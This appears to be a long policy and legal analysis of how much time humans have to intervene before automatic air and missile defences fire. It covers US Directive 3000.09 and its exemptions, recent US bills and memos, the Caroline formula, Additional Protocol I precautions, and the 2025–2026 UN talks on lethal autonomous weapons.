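A subsonic missile comes over the horizon 27.6 km from the ship, flying 5 metres above the water at 290 metres per second. Its heading is one degree off the ship, so it would pass within about 500 metres. It sends no friendly code. Three seconds after detection, it meets every condition of the firing rule. Eight seconds after detection, the equipment is ready and the interceptor launches. The interceptor reaches the missile about 25 seconds later, about 18 km from the ship. An operator has about 5 seconds to prevent the launch once the track matches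 the rule.

Now a neutral country's jet approaches, also from the west. It is 25 km away, flying at 250 metres per second at a height of 80 metres, and it doesn't answer the request either. Its heading is 15 degrees off the ship, so it would pass about 6.5 km away. It meets every condition except the one on heading, so the computer does not fire. About 21 seconds later, when the jet is 20 km away, the pilot turns 14 degrees toward the ship for a better look. The jet now meets every condition, and the computer will fire unless somebody intervenes.

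The computer has applied the rule correctly to both the missile and the jet. The officers decided in advance that any fast, low, silent object heading for the ship was a missile, and they did not foresee that a curious pilot might fly the same way. This is pre-delegation, which means giving permission in advance to use force when stated conditions are met. Adding a condition, such as firing only at objects below 30 metres, would spare this jet but might miss a missile that flies higher for part of its approach.

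The rule also sets how long people have to intervene. In the previous section, this ship had about 63 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile. Under the automatic rule, the ship uses none of that time because it fires as soon as the equipment is ready. If the officers change the first value from 30 km to 15 km, the missile reaches the firing line about 43 seconds after detection, which leaves an operator about 40 seconds to block the shot once the radar has a steady track. The interceptor still meets the missile more than 10 km from the ship. The jet would need 20 seconds to reach the line after its turn, long enough for the crew to try a radio call.

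A commander can let a weapon fire automatically without having it fire at the first opportunity. Waiting does little harm against a single missile, but in a large raid the launcher needs every second to fire its interceptors.

### Guns, rockets and vehicles

Phalanx carries out the whole process from a single mount. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at a target, then assesses whether it has destroyed it. It also ceases fire by itself, according to the older Defense Department fact sheet. The captain's orders limit when the operator may switch it to automatic mode. At its full rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. The navy does not publish the exact target speeds and headings that make the gun open fire.

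Later versions of the gun gave people more to do. The current version can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones, which are harder to tell from harmless traffic than a missile diving at a ship is. Its control stations let operators see and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX.

The US military also uses Phalanx on land, in a version called C-RAM, against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. The army's 2020 manual says that C-RAM engagements "cannot wait" for approval through the usual chain of authorities, so commanders delegate them to the lowest level that the rules allow. The manual calls these engagements "very time sensitive" but doesn't give a number of seconds. It applies the same reasoning to Avenger, a vehicle that fires short-range missiles. Avenger crews usually identify aircraft by sight,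 so delegating to the lowest level can mean letting a sergeant, rather than a computer, decide to fire.

Israel does not publish the full firing rules for Iron Dome. Public accounts usually describe an operator who approves or can cancel interceptions, and some also describe an automatic mode. In either case, the computer has already filtered out any rocket that is predicted to land on open ground, so the operator sees only the rest. If it filters out a rocket by mistake, a town could be left undefended. A needless interception mostly wastes an interceptor, though falling debris can also hurt people.

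Active protection systems for armoured vehicles always fire without a person approving the shot, so the crew's decision is whether to switch the system on. That decision matters most when the blast could injure friendly infantry or civilians nearby. Armies publish little about when crews must switch the system on or off.

The newest automatic guns shoot at small drones. Bullfrog, a turret-mounted machine gun from the Texas company Allen Control Systems, finds, tracks and aims at drones by itself. The company has said that an operator approves each engagement, but also that the gun could work without that approval. The developers of Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret that became public in 2025, say it needs almost no human involvement once it is running. Neither maker has published full firing rules.

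The difference between the two depends on the number of targets as well as their speed. A drone flying at 40 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cross the last 800 metres to a gun. That may be enough time for a person to approve one shot, but eight drones arriving together would leave only 2.5 seconds for each. Bullfrog's users could therefore require consent to fire on a single drone and drop the requirement for a swarm, if their commanders and the software allowed it.

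## What does United States policy say about speed and human judgement?

US policy does not forbid weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Directive 3000.09 determines who in the Pentagon must approve such a weapon before the armed forces develop it and put it into use. Weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks do not need the most senior approval. The Department of Defense included that exemption in the first version of the directive, in November 2012, and widened it in January 2023.

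### The senior review

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before operational use, unless an exemption applies. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

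For the first approval, the officials examine the weapon's design to verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, and that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. They also examine the safeguards against failure and tampering, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second approval, the armed service must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, trained people to use it and completed the legal review. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon with "sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour, though the directive gives no number for that speed either.

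An exemption removes only this review. Designers of an exempt weapon must still allow for appropriate human judgement, testers must test it realistically, and lawyers must review it. The weapon goes through ordinary procurement, and the procurement rules must require officials to document why the exemption applies.

The senior review usually happens years before any attack, so the 11 seconds a missile gives a ship's crew do not limit the time the three officials have to examine the ship's gun. Short warning can therefore explain why a weapon needs an automatic mode, but not, by itself, why fewer people should check the weapon beforehand. The directive gives no reason for the exemption. Familiarity is a plausible one, since the US Navy had used Phalanx for about three decades by 2012. That is a fair reason to exempt an old gun with a long record, but a weaker reason to exempt a new design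 whose software nobody has used in combat.

### Conditions of the exemption

To qualify as a defence against sudden or massed attack, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement.
- It selects and engages only "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.
- Its purpose is local defence, to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".
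- It protects an installation with personnel, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board.

An attack qualifies if it is either time-critical or a saturation attack. Fifty slow drones can therefore qualify because of their number, even if each one alone would leave plenty of time to respond.

The condition about materiel replaced a 2012 phrase that ruled out "selecting humans as targets". Neither wording makes clear how it applies to equipment with people inside. On an ordinary reading, a patrol boat is materiel, so a weapon that selects the boat may meet the condition even though the shot would kill the crew.

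The supervision condition is hard to meet under extreme time pressure, because stopping a shot also takes time. An operator can meet it if they already know that a friendly aircraft is returning and need only a moment to block an engagement. An operator who fails to stop the first mistaken shot but prevents the next may also meet it, because the directive's definition refers to "unacceptable" damage rather than all damage. If a system must act within a fraction of a second to protect an armoured vehicle, the operator can only prevent later shots.

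### What changed in 2023

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets an exempt defensive weapon may select | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Defence of installations with personnel | Exempt | Exempt, including when the weapon is somewhere else |
| Defence of ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt if on board or networked |
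| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt, whether or not the attack is time-critical |
| Limits within which a weapon must complete an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |

In networked defence, the weapon may be in a different place from the people it protects. A missile battery 20 km from an airfield can now qualify for the exemption, and so can a launcher on one ship that defends another. However, a data link that lets a distant launcher fire can also carry warning from a distant radar, which weakens the claim that a crew has no time to decide. The exemption still refers to "local defense", but the directive does not define how close a weapon must be to count as local.

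The exemption for defending drones and uncrewed vessels is looser. It requires an operator to supervise the weapon and limits it to materiel targets, but it does not mention local defence, time-critical attacks or saturation attacks. A gun on an uncrewed boat that fires automatically at an approaching vessel could qualify even if its supervisor had ten minutes to decide, and the approaching vessel may well have people aboard. If speed justifies skipping the senior review, the conditions should be stricter where there is no crew to protect, but they are easier to meet.

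There is still a case for the exemption, because an uncrewed boat has nobody on board to work the gun and a remote operator may see too little to handle each engagement by hand. But that argument concerns distance and communications rather than speed, and an operator with a poor connection will also struggle to supervise the gun.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. The 2023 text narrows this exemption to weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act as autonomous weapons.

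Opinions differed on how much the update had changed. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official article, said the core of the directive was unchanged. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) said the new version seemed designed to help put autonomous weapons into service. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the process without imposing major new limits. All three descriptions fit the text, which kept the duty to allow human judgement but let more weapons avoid the senior review.

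### "Time-critical" without a number

Neither version defines "time-critical" or gives it a number of seconds.

There are good reasons not to set a fixed time limit. Officials classify a weapon while engineers are still designing it, before anybody knows what attack it will face. A limit of 30 seconds would exclude a single subsonic missile aimed at the illustrative ship but include a supersonic one, or eight subsonic ones arriving together, although the same weapon might face all three. A ship with a poor radar would also qualify more easily, because it has less time to respond.

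Flexible wording also lasts longer. Horowitz told NOTUS that his office drafted the 2023 version so that it could adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be outdated six months after it is adopted.

The main objection is that nobody can check whether a weapon is a defence against time-critical attacks. A programme office that would rather avoid two rounds of senior approval has a reason to say that it is. The directive requires officials to document that conclusion but not to calculate how much time an attack would leave to respond, so they could easily use the response time that the force would like instead. The term "time-critical" could also cover cases that have little in common, such as a rocket fired from across a street and a slow drone that a radar detects seven minutes away.

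The need for secrecy is a good reason to hide a weapon's firing rules, but a weak reason to keep the policy's wording vague, because stating a threshold for the review would reveal only which projects senior officials examine.

The Pentagon could require a time estimate for each weapon without setting a universal number. A programme office would state the expected speed and number of targets, the detection distance, the system's reaction time and the time left for human judgement. Reviewers could then ask whether an earlier warning or a second operator would remove any shortage of time. Estimates with sensitive figures could be classified. Preparing the estimates would take little extra work, because engineers already need most of these figures to design the weapon.

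### How long an engagement may last

The directive requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the timeframe that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The rule applies to exempt weapons too.

Suppose a commander sends out a drone to search for a missile launcher for 20 minutes. If it has not finished by then, it must stop or check with its operator, and if it has lost radio contact, it must stop. The rule limits how long a weapon can act on an earlier decision, but it sets no minimum time for anyone to think before the weapon fires.

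The commander chooses the time limit. One commander might allow five minutes in a town and another two hours over open sea, and both would comply as long as the weapon kept to the time they intended. Since 2023, the weapon must also keep to an intended area. This helps when the target can move, but it would not settle whether tanks that have scattered within the area are still the target the commander chose. The rule makes little practical difference for a gun that fires at a missile for a few seconds.

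### Cyber weapons, mines and urgent need

The directive, including its duty to allow appropriate human judgement, does not apply to some weapons, such as cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The law of war and other policies still cover them.

The directive excludes both cyber weapons and mines, so it does not sort weapons purely by how much time a person has to decide. Software can act in milliseconds, far too fast for anyone to supervise, while a sea mine can lie unattended for months before it explodes under a ship. The directive does not explain either exclusion, though separate treaties and policies on mines may be part of the reason.

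The directive also doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, so it probably leaves out much of the software that recommends targets. Bondar and Mande argue in a paper for CSIS that it should cover such software. A House draft of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that can "materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

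In a case of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review for a weapon that would otherwise need it. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The 2012 version stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review, and the 2023 version omits that sentence. However, the waiver covers only the rules on senior approval, and a separate paragraph requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver also does not cover the duty to allow human judgement, which is in another part of the directive. On a close reading, the directive lets the Pentagon skip the senior officials' check when the need is urgent, but does not permit a weapon that leaves no room for human judgement.

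*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver is expected to last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

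### Three weapons under the directive

A rapid-firing gun on a crewed warship is the easiest case to decide, and it is exempt from the senior review. In automatic mode, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system that defends a ship with people on board against missiles, which leave the crew only seconds to respond.

The answer could change if the navy wanted the same gun to fire automatically at small boats, which probably have people in them. A boat travelling at 20 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 2 km. The policy does not define "time-critical", so it is unclear whether such an attack would qualify. If the navy put the gun on an uncrewed ship, it could use the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels and would not have to show that the attack was time-critical.

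Suppose an air base keeps a rack of small interceptor drones that launch together, divide an incoming swarm among themselves and ram the attackers. An operator can call them off by radio. If twenty slow drones appear at once, the operator has about 22 seconds for each under the earlier assumptions, so the swarm could reasonably count as a saturation attack. The weapon is exempt, and since 2023 the rack has not had to be on the base.

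A single slow drone might leave the base about seven minutes to respond. The interceptors would be the same, but this would not be a saturation attack, and it would be hard to call it time-critical. The directive forbids senior regional commanders to use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, so a base that left its interceptors in automatic mode against a lone drone might break the rules. It is difficult to be sure because the directive does not define "time-critical". If the interceptors flew on to destroy the trucks that had launched the swarm, they would be attacking rather than intercepting, and the weapon would need the senior review.

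A loitering attack drone circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. If it can pick out any tank in the area by itself, it is autonomous and needs approval before development and again before use. If an operator selects each target and the drone has no autonomous mode, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from these approvals. An autonomous drone would still need both approvals if the tanks were likely to disappear within a minute, because the exemption for time pressure covers attacks that a defender must intercept, not enemies who may escape.

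Attacking only equipment does not exempt a weapon from senior review either. Israel's Harpy, which Just Security describes as arguably autonomous since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys them. If the United States developed such a weapon today, it would need the review because it would not be defending anything from an incoming attack.

### The overdue update

NSPM-11, the memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The White House also ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon had taken more than ten years to replace the 2012 version.

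As of 5 December 2026, no updated directive appears to be public. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set dates for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, but Vincent (2026) does not list a new directive among the milestones in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it. Basumallik and colleagues note that a law for fiscal year 2024 requires it to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members could hear of an update before the public does.

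NSPM-11 could support quite different revisions. It orders officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might mean more exemptions. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Read strictly, this requirement would be hard to reconcile with weapons that act before a supervisor can respond. The memorandum mentions "time-sensitive" missions but again does not specify a length of time.

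### Proposals in Congress

Some senators want to write part of the policy into law. In June, a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a weapon, the weapon would have to record how it chose targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. Those records would give officials evidence, largely missing from public debate, of how often supervisors have enough time to intervene.

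Much of the draft follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. In their summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) argue that competition with China and Russia requires speed and that "speed must be matched with care". They mean the speed at which the armed forces adopt AI, which does not directly affect how long an operator has to decide.

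The bill sets out two "levels of human judgment", defined by the risk to life if a weapon fails. The first level covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk, and the second covers those whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk. Neither level specifies what an operator must know or how long the operator needs.

The bill's exemptions could also be wider than the directive's. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", but sets no numerical threshold for such attacks. Unlike the directive, it does not require the weapons to be used for local defence or people to be present at the place under attack. The directive exempts such weapons only from the senior review, whereas the bill would exempt them from its general requirements, including that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement.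 A separate ban on using lethal force without such judgement would still apply. But shooting at an incoming missile, which has nobody aboard, may not count as lethal force, so the weapons that fire fastest could be subject to fewer requirements than they are now.

Other parts of the bill are stricter. Approvals would expire after three years, and a weapon without continuous human monitoring would need to pass a review. The secretary of defence could exempt such a weapon from the bill's rules only after finding that it is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and giving Congress 30 days to object.

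Senator Mark Kelly also sponsored an amendment that would write the directive into law, including both its permission for automatic fire and its requirement to allow human judgement. Small Wars Journal (2026) therefore overstated the amendment's effect when it reported that the amendment would effectively override the president's order by keeping people involved in the kill chain.

A U.S. House bill from July 2026, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, instead makes an exception for engaging missiles, munitions or other weapons used against the United States or its forces. A test based on the type of target is easier to check than one based on urgency, since officials can see whether a system is built to shoot at missiles or at boats. But the exception would also cover automatic fire at a missile slow enough to give the crew several minutes to decide.

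None of these proposals is law, and the House and Senate would have to agree on the text of the defence bill. The House committee's version leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Treating delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, ExecutiveGov reports.

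The delays that the policy aims to cut are mostly administrative. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. If an official has not answered a request within 30 days, whoever made it must notify Hegseth's office. For tested systems, the Pentagon wants to cut the time for approving network connections and software from months to days or weeks. The policy still does not specify how much time an operator needs to judge a target.

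The official announcement, which the St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons in operations. The memo therefore does not authorise automatic fire. Guidance from December 2025 had already given commanders considerable discretion to defend the airspace over bases in the United States, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

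The memo does change officials' incentives. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version, dated 5 November, requires officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Recording that risk is sensible, because a base without working defences may lose aircraft or people while it waits for approval. But an official who must justify every refusal will probably approve more of the doubtful requests.

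The memo's changes could matter most for automatic weapons that are already exempt from the senior review. An interceptor designed for swarms would go through only the ordinary safety and legal checks, which the memo speeds up. Services can no longer repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials can grant temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Skipping duplicate tests does little harm if the first test was good, but a test over an empty desert range may reveal little about how an automatic gun will behave beside a civilian airport.

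## What do international law and other governments require when time is short?

No treaty sets how many seconds a person must have before a weapon fires. Governments argued about using force in haste long before automatic weapons existed, and the formula that lawyers still quote comes from a dispute over a steamboat.

### "No moment for deliberation"

In December 1837 a privately owned American steamer, the Caroline, was carrying men and supplies across the Niagara River to rebels fighting British rule in Canada. A British party crossed the river at night, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

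Webster then said Britain would have to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight or tried to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Nearly all of these conditions concern whether the British had a slower option.

Taken literally, the formula would rule out almost any planned action, including the raid itself, since the officers who organised it must have deliberated. Lawyers treat the formula as a test of whether a state may use force to head off an attack. The judges at Nuremberg used it that way in 1946, when they rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

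Some governments now interpret imminence more loosely. In 2017 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that whether an attack is imminent depends partly on whether the defender will get another chance to act effectively. A ship's crew faces the same question when it works out the last moment an interceptor can still reach a missile. But a government's last chance may come weeks before the attack, so ministers can call an attack imminent and still have plenty of time to think.

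The Caroline formula allows force when there is no moment to deliberate, but it does not by itself justify automatic fire, because somebody still has to establish that force is needed. The illustrative ship's firing rule could not do that, since the curious neutral pilot met all its conditions. The formula supports automatic fire better when the target is unmistakably a missile. It was also written to judge states, and it leaves open whether a minister, a captain or a preset rule should make the decision.

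### Warnings when time permits

The unclassified part of the 2005 US standing rules of engagement covers decisions at the level of a ship or a patrol. It directs commanders to warn a force that is acting in a hostile way, and to give it a chance to withdraw, when "time and circumstances permit". It also states that an "imminent" use of force need not be immediate. It gives no specific length of time for either term.

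Whether time permits a warning can depend on a setting that the crew chose earlier. With the neutral jet, there was time for a radio call only if the officers had set the firing distance at 15 km instead of 30. Officers who set up automatic fire should therefore consider, when they write the rule, whether time will permit a warning, because the weapon will not assess this before it fires. This is not explicit in the rules of engagement. Considering it would make little difference for missiles, which cannot heed a warning, but a good deal for boats and aircraft, whose crews can.

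### Does "feasible" shrink as time shrinks?

International humanitarian law, the law that governs how parties to a war may fight, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises its main demands: parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out those precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

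- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive
- give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

The protocol's rules on attacks also cover defensive fire, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that shoots at an incoming aircraft is therefore carrying out an attack. For fighting at sea and in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which lawyers usually read as slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". Israel, Türkiye and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war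 manual also requires feasible precautions.

"Feasible" has a settled meaning. When Britain joined the protocol, it took the word to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, define feasible precautions the same way. So fewer precautions are feasible when there is less time. A crew with 11 seconds cannot check everything that a crew with seven minutes can, and it is not legally at fault for skipping steps it had no time to take.

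That excuse covers only the steps that must be taken within those 11 seconds. An officer who writes a firing rule on Monday for a ship that may come under attack on Wednesday has two days, in which it is feasible to look up airline routes, mark out a corridor for friendly aircraft and decide how close an object may come before the weapon fires. When a crew will have little time to check a target, avoiding a mistaken attack must depend more on precautions taken beforehand.

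Other duties do not depend on feasibility. Forces may never make civilians the object of an attack, however little time they have. The protocol requires them to presume that a person is a civilian when they are in doubt. Britain attached a statement that this presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The law is unsettled on how much doubt a crew may have and still fire when it believes it is about to be hit.

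How the law applies is less clear when the defender caused the shortage of time. Suppose a fleet commander keeps an available radar aircraft on deck, and a ship then has 11 seconds to deal with a missile when it could have had several minutes. The crew can fairly say that it did everything practicable with the sensors it had. The commander has a weaker case, because he also planned the operation, and flying the aircraft may have been practicable at that stage. The argument does not extend to a government that never bought the aircraft, because Article 57 governs how people plan and carry out attacks, not how governments set defence budgets.

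The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to apply to automatic fire. It applies if a reason to cancel "becomes apparent", and nothing becomes apparent to a supervisor who is not looking or has no time to understand what is on the screen. The comparison with ordinary missiles, which often fly unsupervised after launch, only partly resolves this problem, because the person who launches one has usually just looked at the target. With an automatic weapon, a person may have last looked at the situation hours earlier, when nobody could see the target.

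In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the United States asked when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that a target is military. A decision-maker who has no time to check the assessment relies on it entirely, and whether that is reasonable depends on what people learned about the machine in testing.

### What other governments have written

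*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British defence ministry's 2022 policy paper on military AI, rejects a single level of human control for all weapons. It warns that real-time human supervision can needlessly limit some of them. For example, a ship's defences against hypersonic weapons may have to open fire faster than a person could react.

On the figures used earlier, that is true of a hypersonic missile skimming the sea, but not of one flying at high altitude that the ship detects 200 km away. Britain's example therefore applies only to some combinations of missile and radar.

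In 2015 two Dutch advisory bodies defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria after a person has decided to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. They placed human control in a "wider loop" that includes planning and the choice of weapon, and the Dutch government largely accepted their approach. By that definition, an automatic gun that its crew can stop is not an autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon would call it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

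France allows more autonomy. In 2019 Florence Parly, then defence minister, said France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond human control. The ministry's ethics committee explained in 2021 that this referred to weapons that can change their own operating rules and act without any human commander assessing the situation. The committee accepted partly autonomous weapons, subject to safeguards. A gun that follows fixed rules would not be ruled out under this definition, however fast it fires.

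In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons by a set of features, including no human control throughout their operation and no way to terminate them once started. On that wording, a working off switch would keep a weapon outside the category, even if the switch took a minute to use and the missile took ten seconds to arrive. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they also set no time limit for doing so.

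At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that human control is an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

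Israel objects to any wording that implies continuous supervision. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of a meeting held in late August or September, its delegate said that people might exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Canada similarly said that the necessary actions could be taken before or during an attack and could amount to direct or indirect control.

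These governments differ on whether they want new law, but they broadly agree that a person can judge in advance, so they can all easily accept automatic missile defence. Like the American policy, their shared position does not specify how far in advance the person may judge or how much that person must know.

At separate UN talks on military AI, many participants warned that faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. They were talking mainly about systems that advise commanders. When using these systems, armed forces themselves set much of the pace of decisions.

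### The draft of December 2025

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties, which generally decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draw up "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft after each round of talks.

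The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other such weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the text, states should secure this through measures including limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself.

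The illustrative ship could meet most of these limits on an ordinary day at sea. Its captain might restrict automatic fire to missiles approaching from the west for the next two hours and allow no more than ten interceptors. The cap on engagements would be difficult because, although it would stop a faulty weapon from firing all its interceptors at a flock of birds, it would also stop a working one from engaging an eleventh missile. A captain who expects a saturation attack would want a high cap, and the draft would allow it because it sets no maximum for any of the four limits.

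None of them would reliably save the neutral jet. Limiting a weapon to missiles helps only if the weapon can tell a missile from a jet, and the ship's rule could not distinguish the two.

Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it, or do both. The draft gives no time limit for "timely". Because states can choose the mechanism instead, a weapon might comply without leaving a supervisor any time to intervene, provided that it eventually disabled itself. That makes sense for a drone that has lost its radio link, but if a weapon fires within seconds, a mechanism that disables it an hour later can't prevent the first mistaken shot.

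### Singapore's objection

Delegates disagreed about people's ability to stop a weapon in the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026. One proposal, apparently from Ireland, would have required people to retain the capacity to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in practice. The delegate gave the hypothetical example of air defence against threats that arrive "in a matter of seconds", when a person would probably lack the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully.

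This is often right for a single engagement. Once the subsonic missile in the earlier example matched the ship's firing rule, an operator had about 5 seconds to block the launch. But "the operation of the system" lasts much longer than one engagement. A weapon may be in automatic mode for six hours and fire for only twenty seconds. During the rest of that time, its crew can narrow the firing rule, put the launchers on standby or switch to manual fire because an airliner is due. People could keep that ability throughout the operation even if they could not stop every shot. Singapore's objection is valid against a strict reading of the Irish wording, but a clearer text could have ruled out that reading, and Singapore offered to work on alternatives.

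The same delegate's second point is harder to answer. The legal test is based on the effects people expect a weapon to have in normal use, and it does not require perfect prediction. A captain may therefore have acted lawfully even if the weapon later hits something nobody foresaw.

The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of war, was closer to Singapore's than one might expect. Its delegate agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

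The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would do this by banning the weapons that are hardest to control and restricting the others. In presenting its working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank or a missile is military by nature. A civilian lorry becomes a military objective only when somebody uses it for a military purpose, such as carrying ammunition, and that use may have ended by the time a weapon arrives.

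Missile defence easily meets those limits, because a missile is always a military target and has nobody aboard. The limits would be much more restrictive for a drone that hunts for lorries or soldiers. Singapore's example is therefore a poor guide to the weapons that governments disagree about.

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and to keep its paragraph on the human role. It calls for "meaningful human control". The fastest defences would not meet that standard if it requires a chance to intervene in every engagement, but they might if limits that people set beforehand count as control. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and regulate others, so under its proposal the legality of some weapons would depend on what the phrase means.

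The more practical disagreement was over whether the limits were compulsory. Canada's delegate did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to circumstances. Bangladesh's delegate feared that wording such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. The Red Cross considered the limits a bare minimum. Its delegate pointed out that they were already general and set no maximum area or time for an autonomous weapon's operation. The delegate also asked for the return of the limit on the number of engagements, which had been in the December draft but was no longer in the text.

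### What the adopted text kept and lost

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September. The text is not binding. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

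Human Rights Watch also notes that the final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It narrows the legal standard from international law in general to humanitarian law. The chair described that last change as a reference to the international law "applicable in armed conflict", which could cover somewhat more than humanitarian law.

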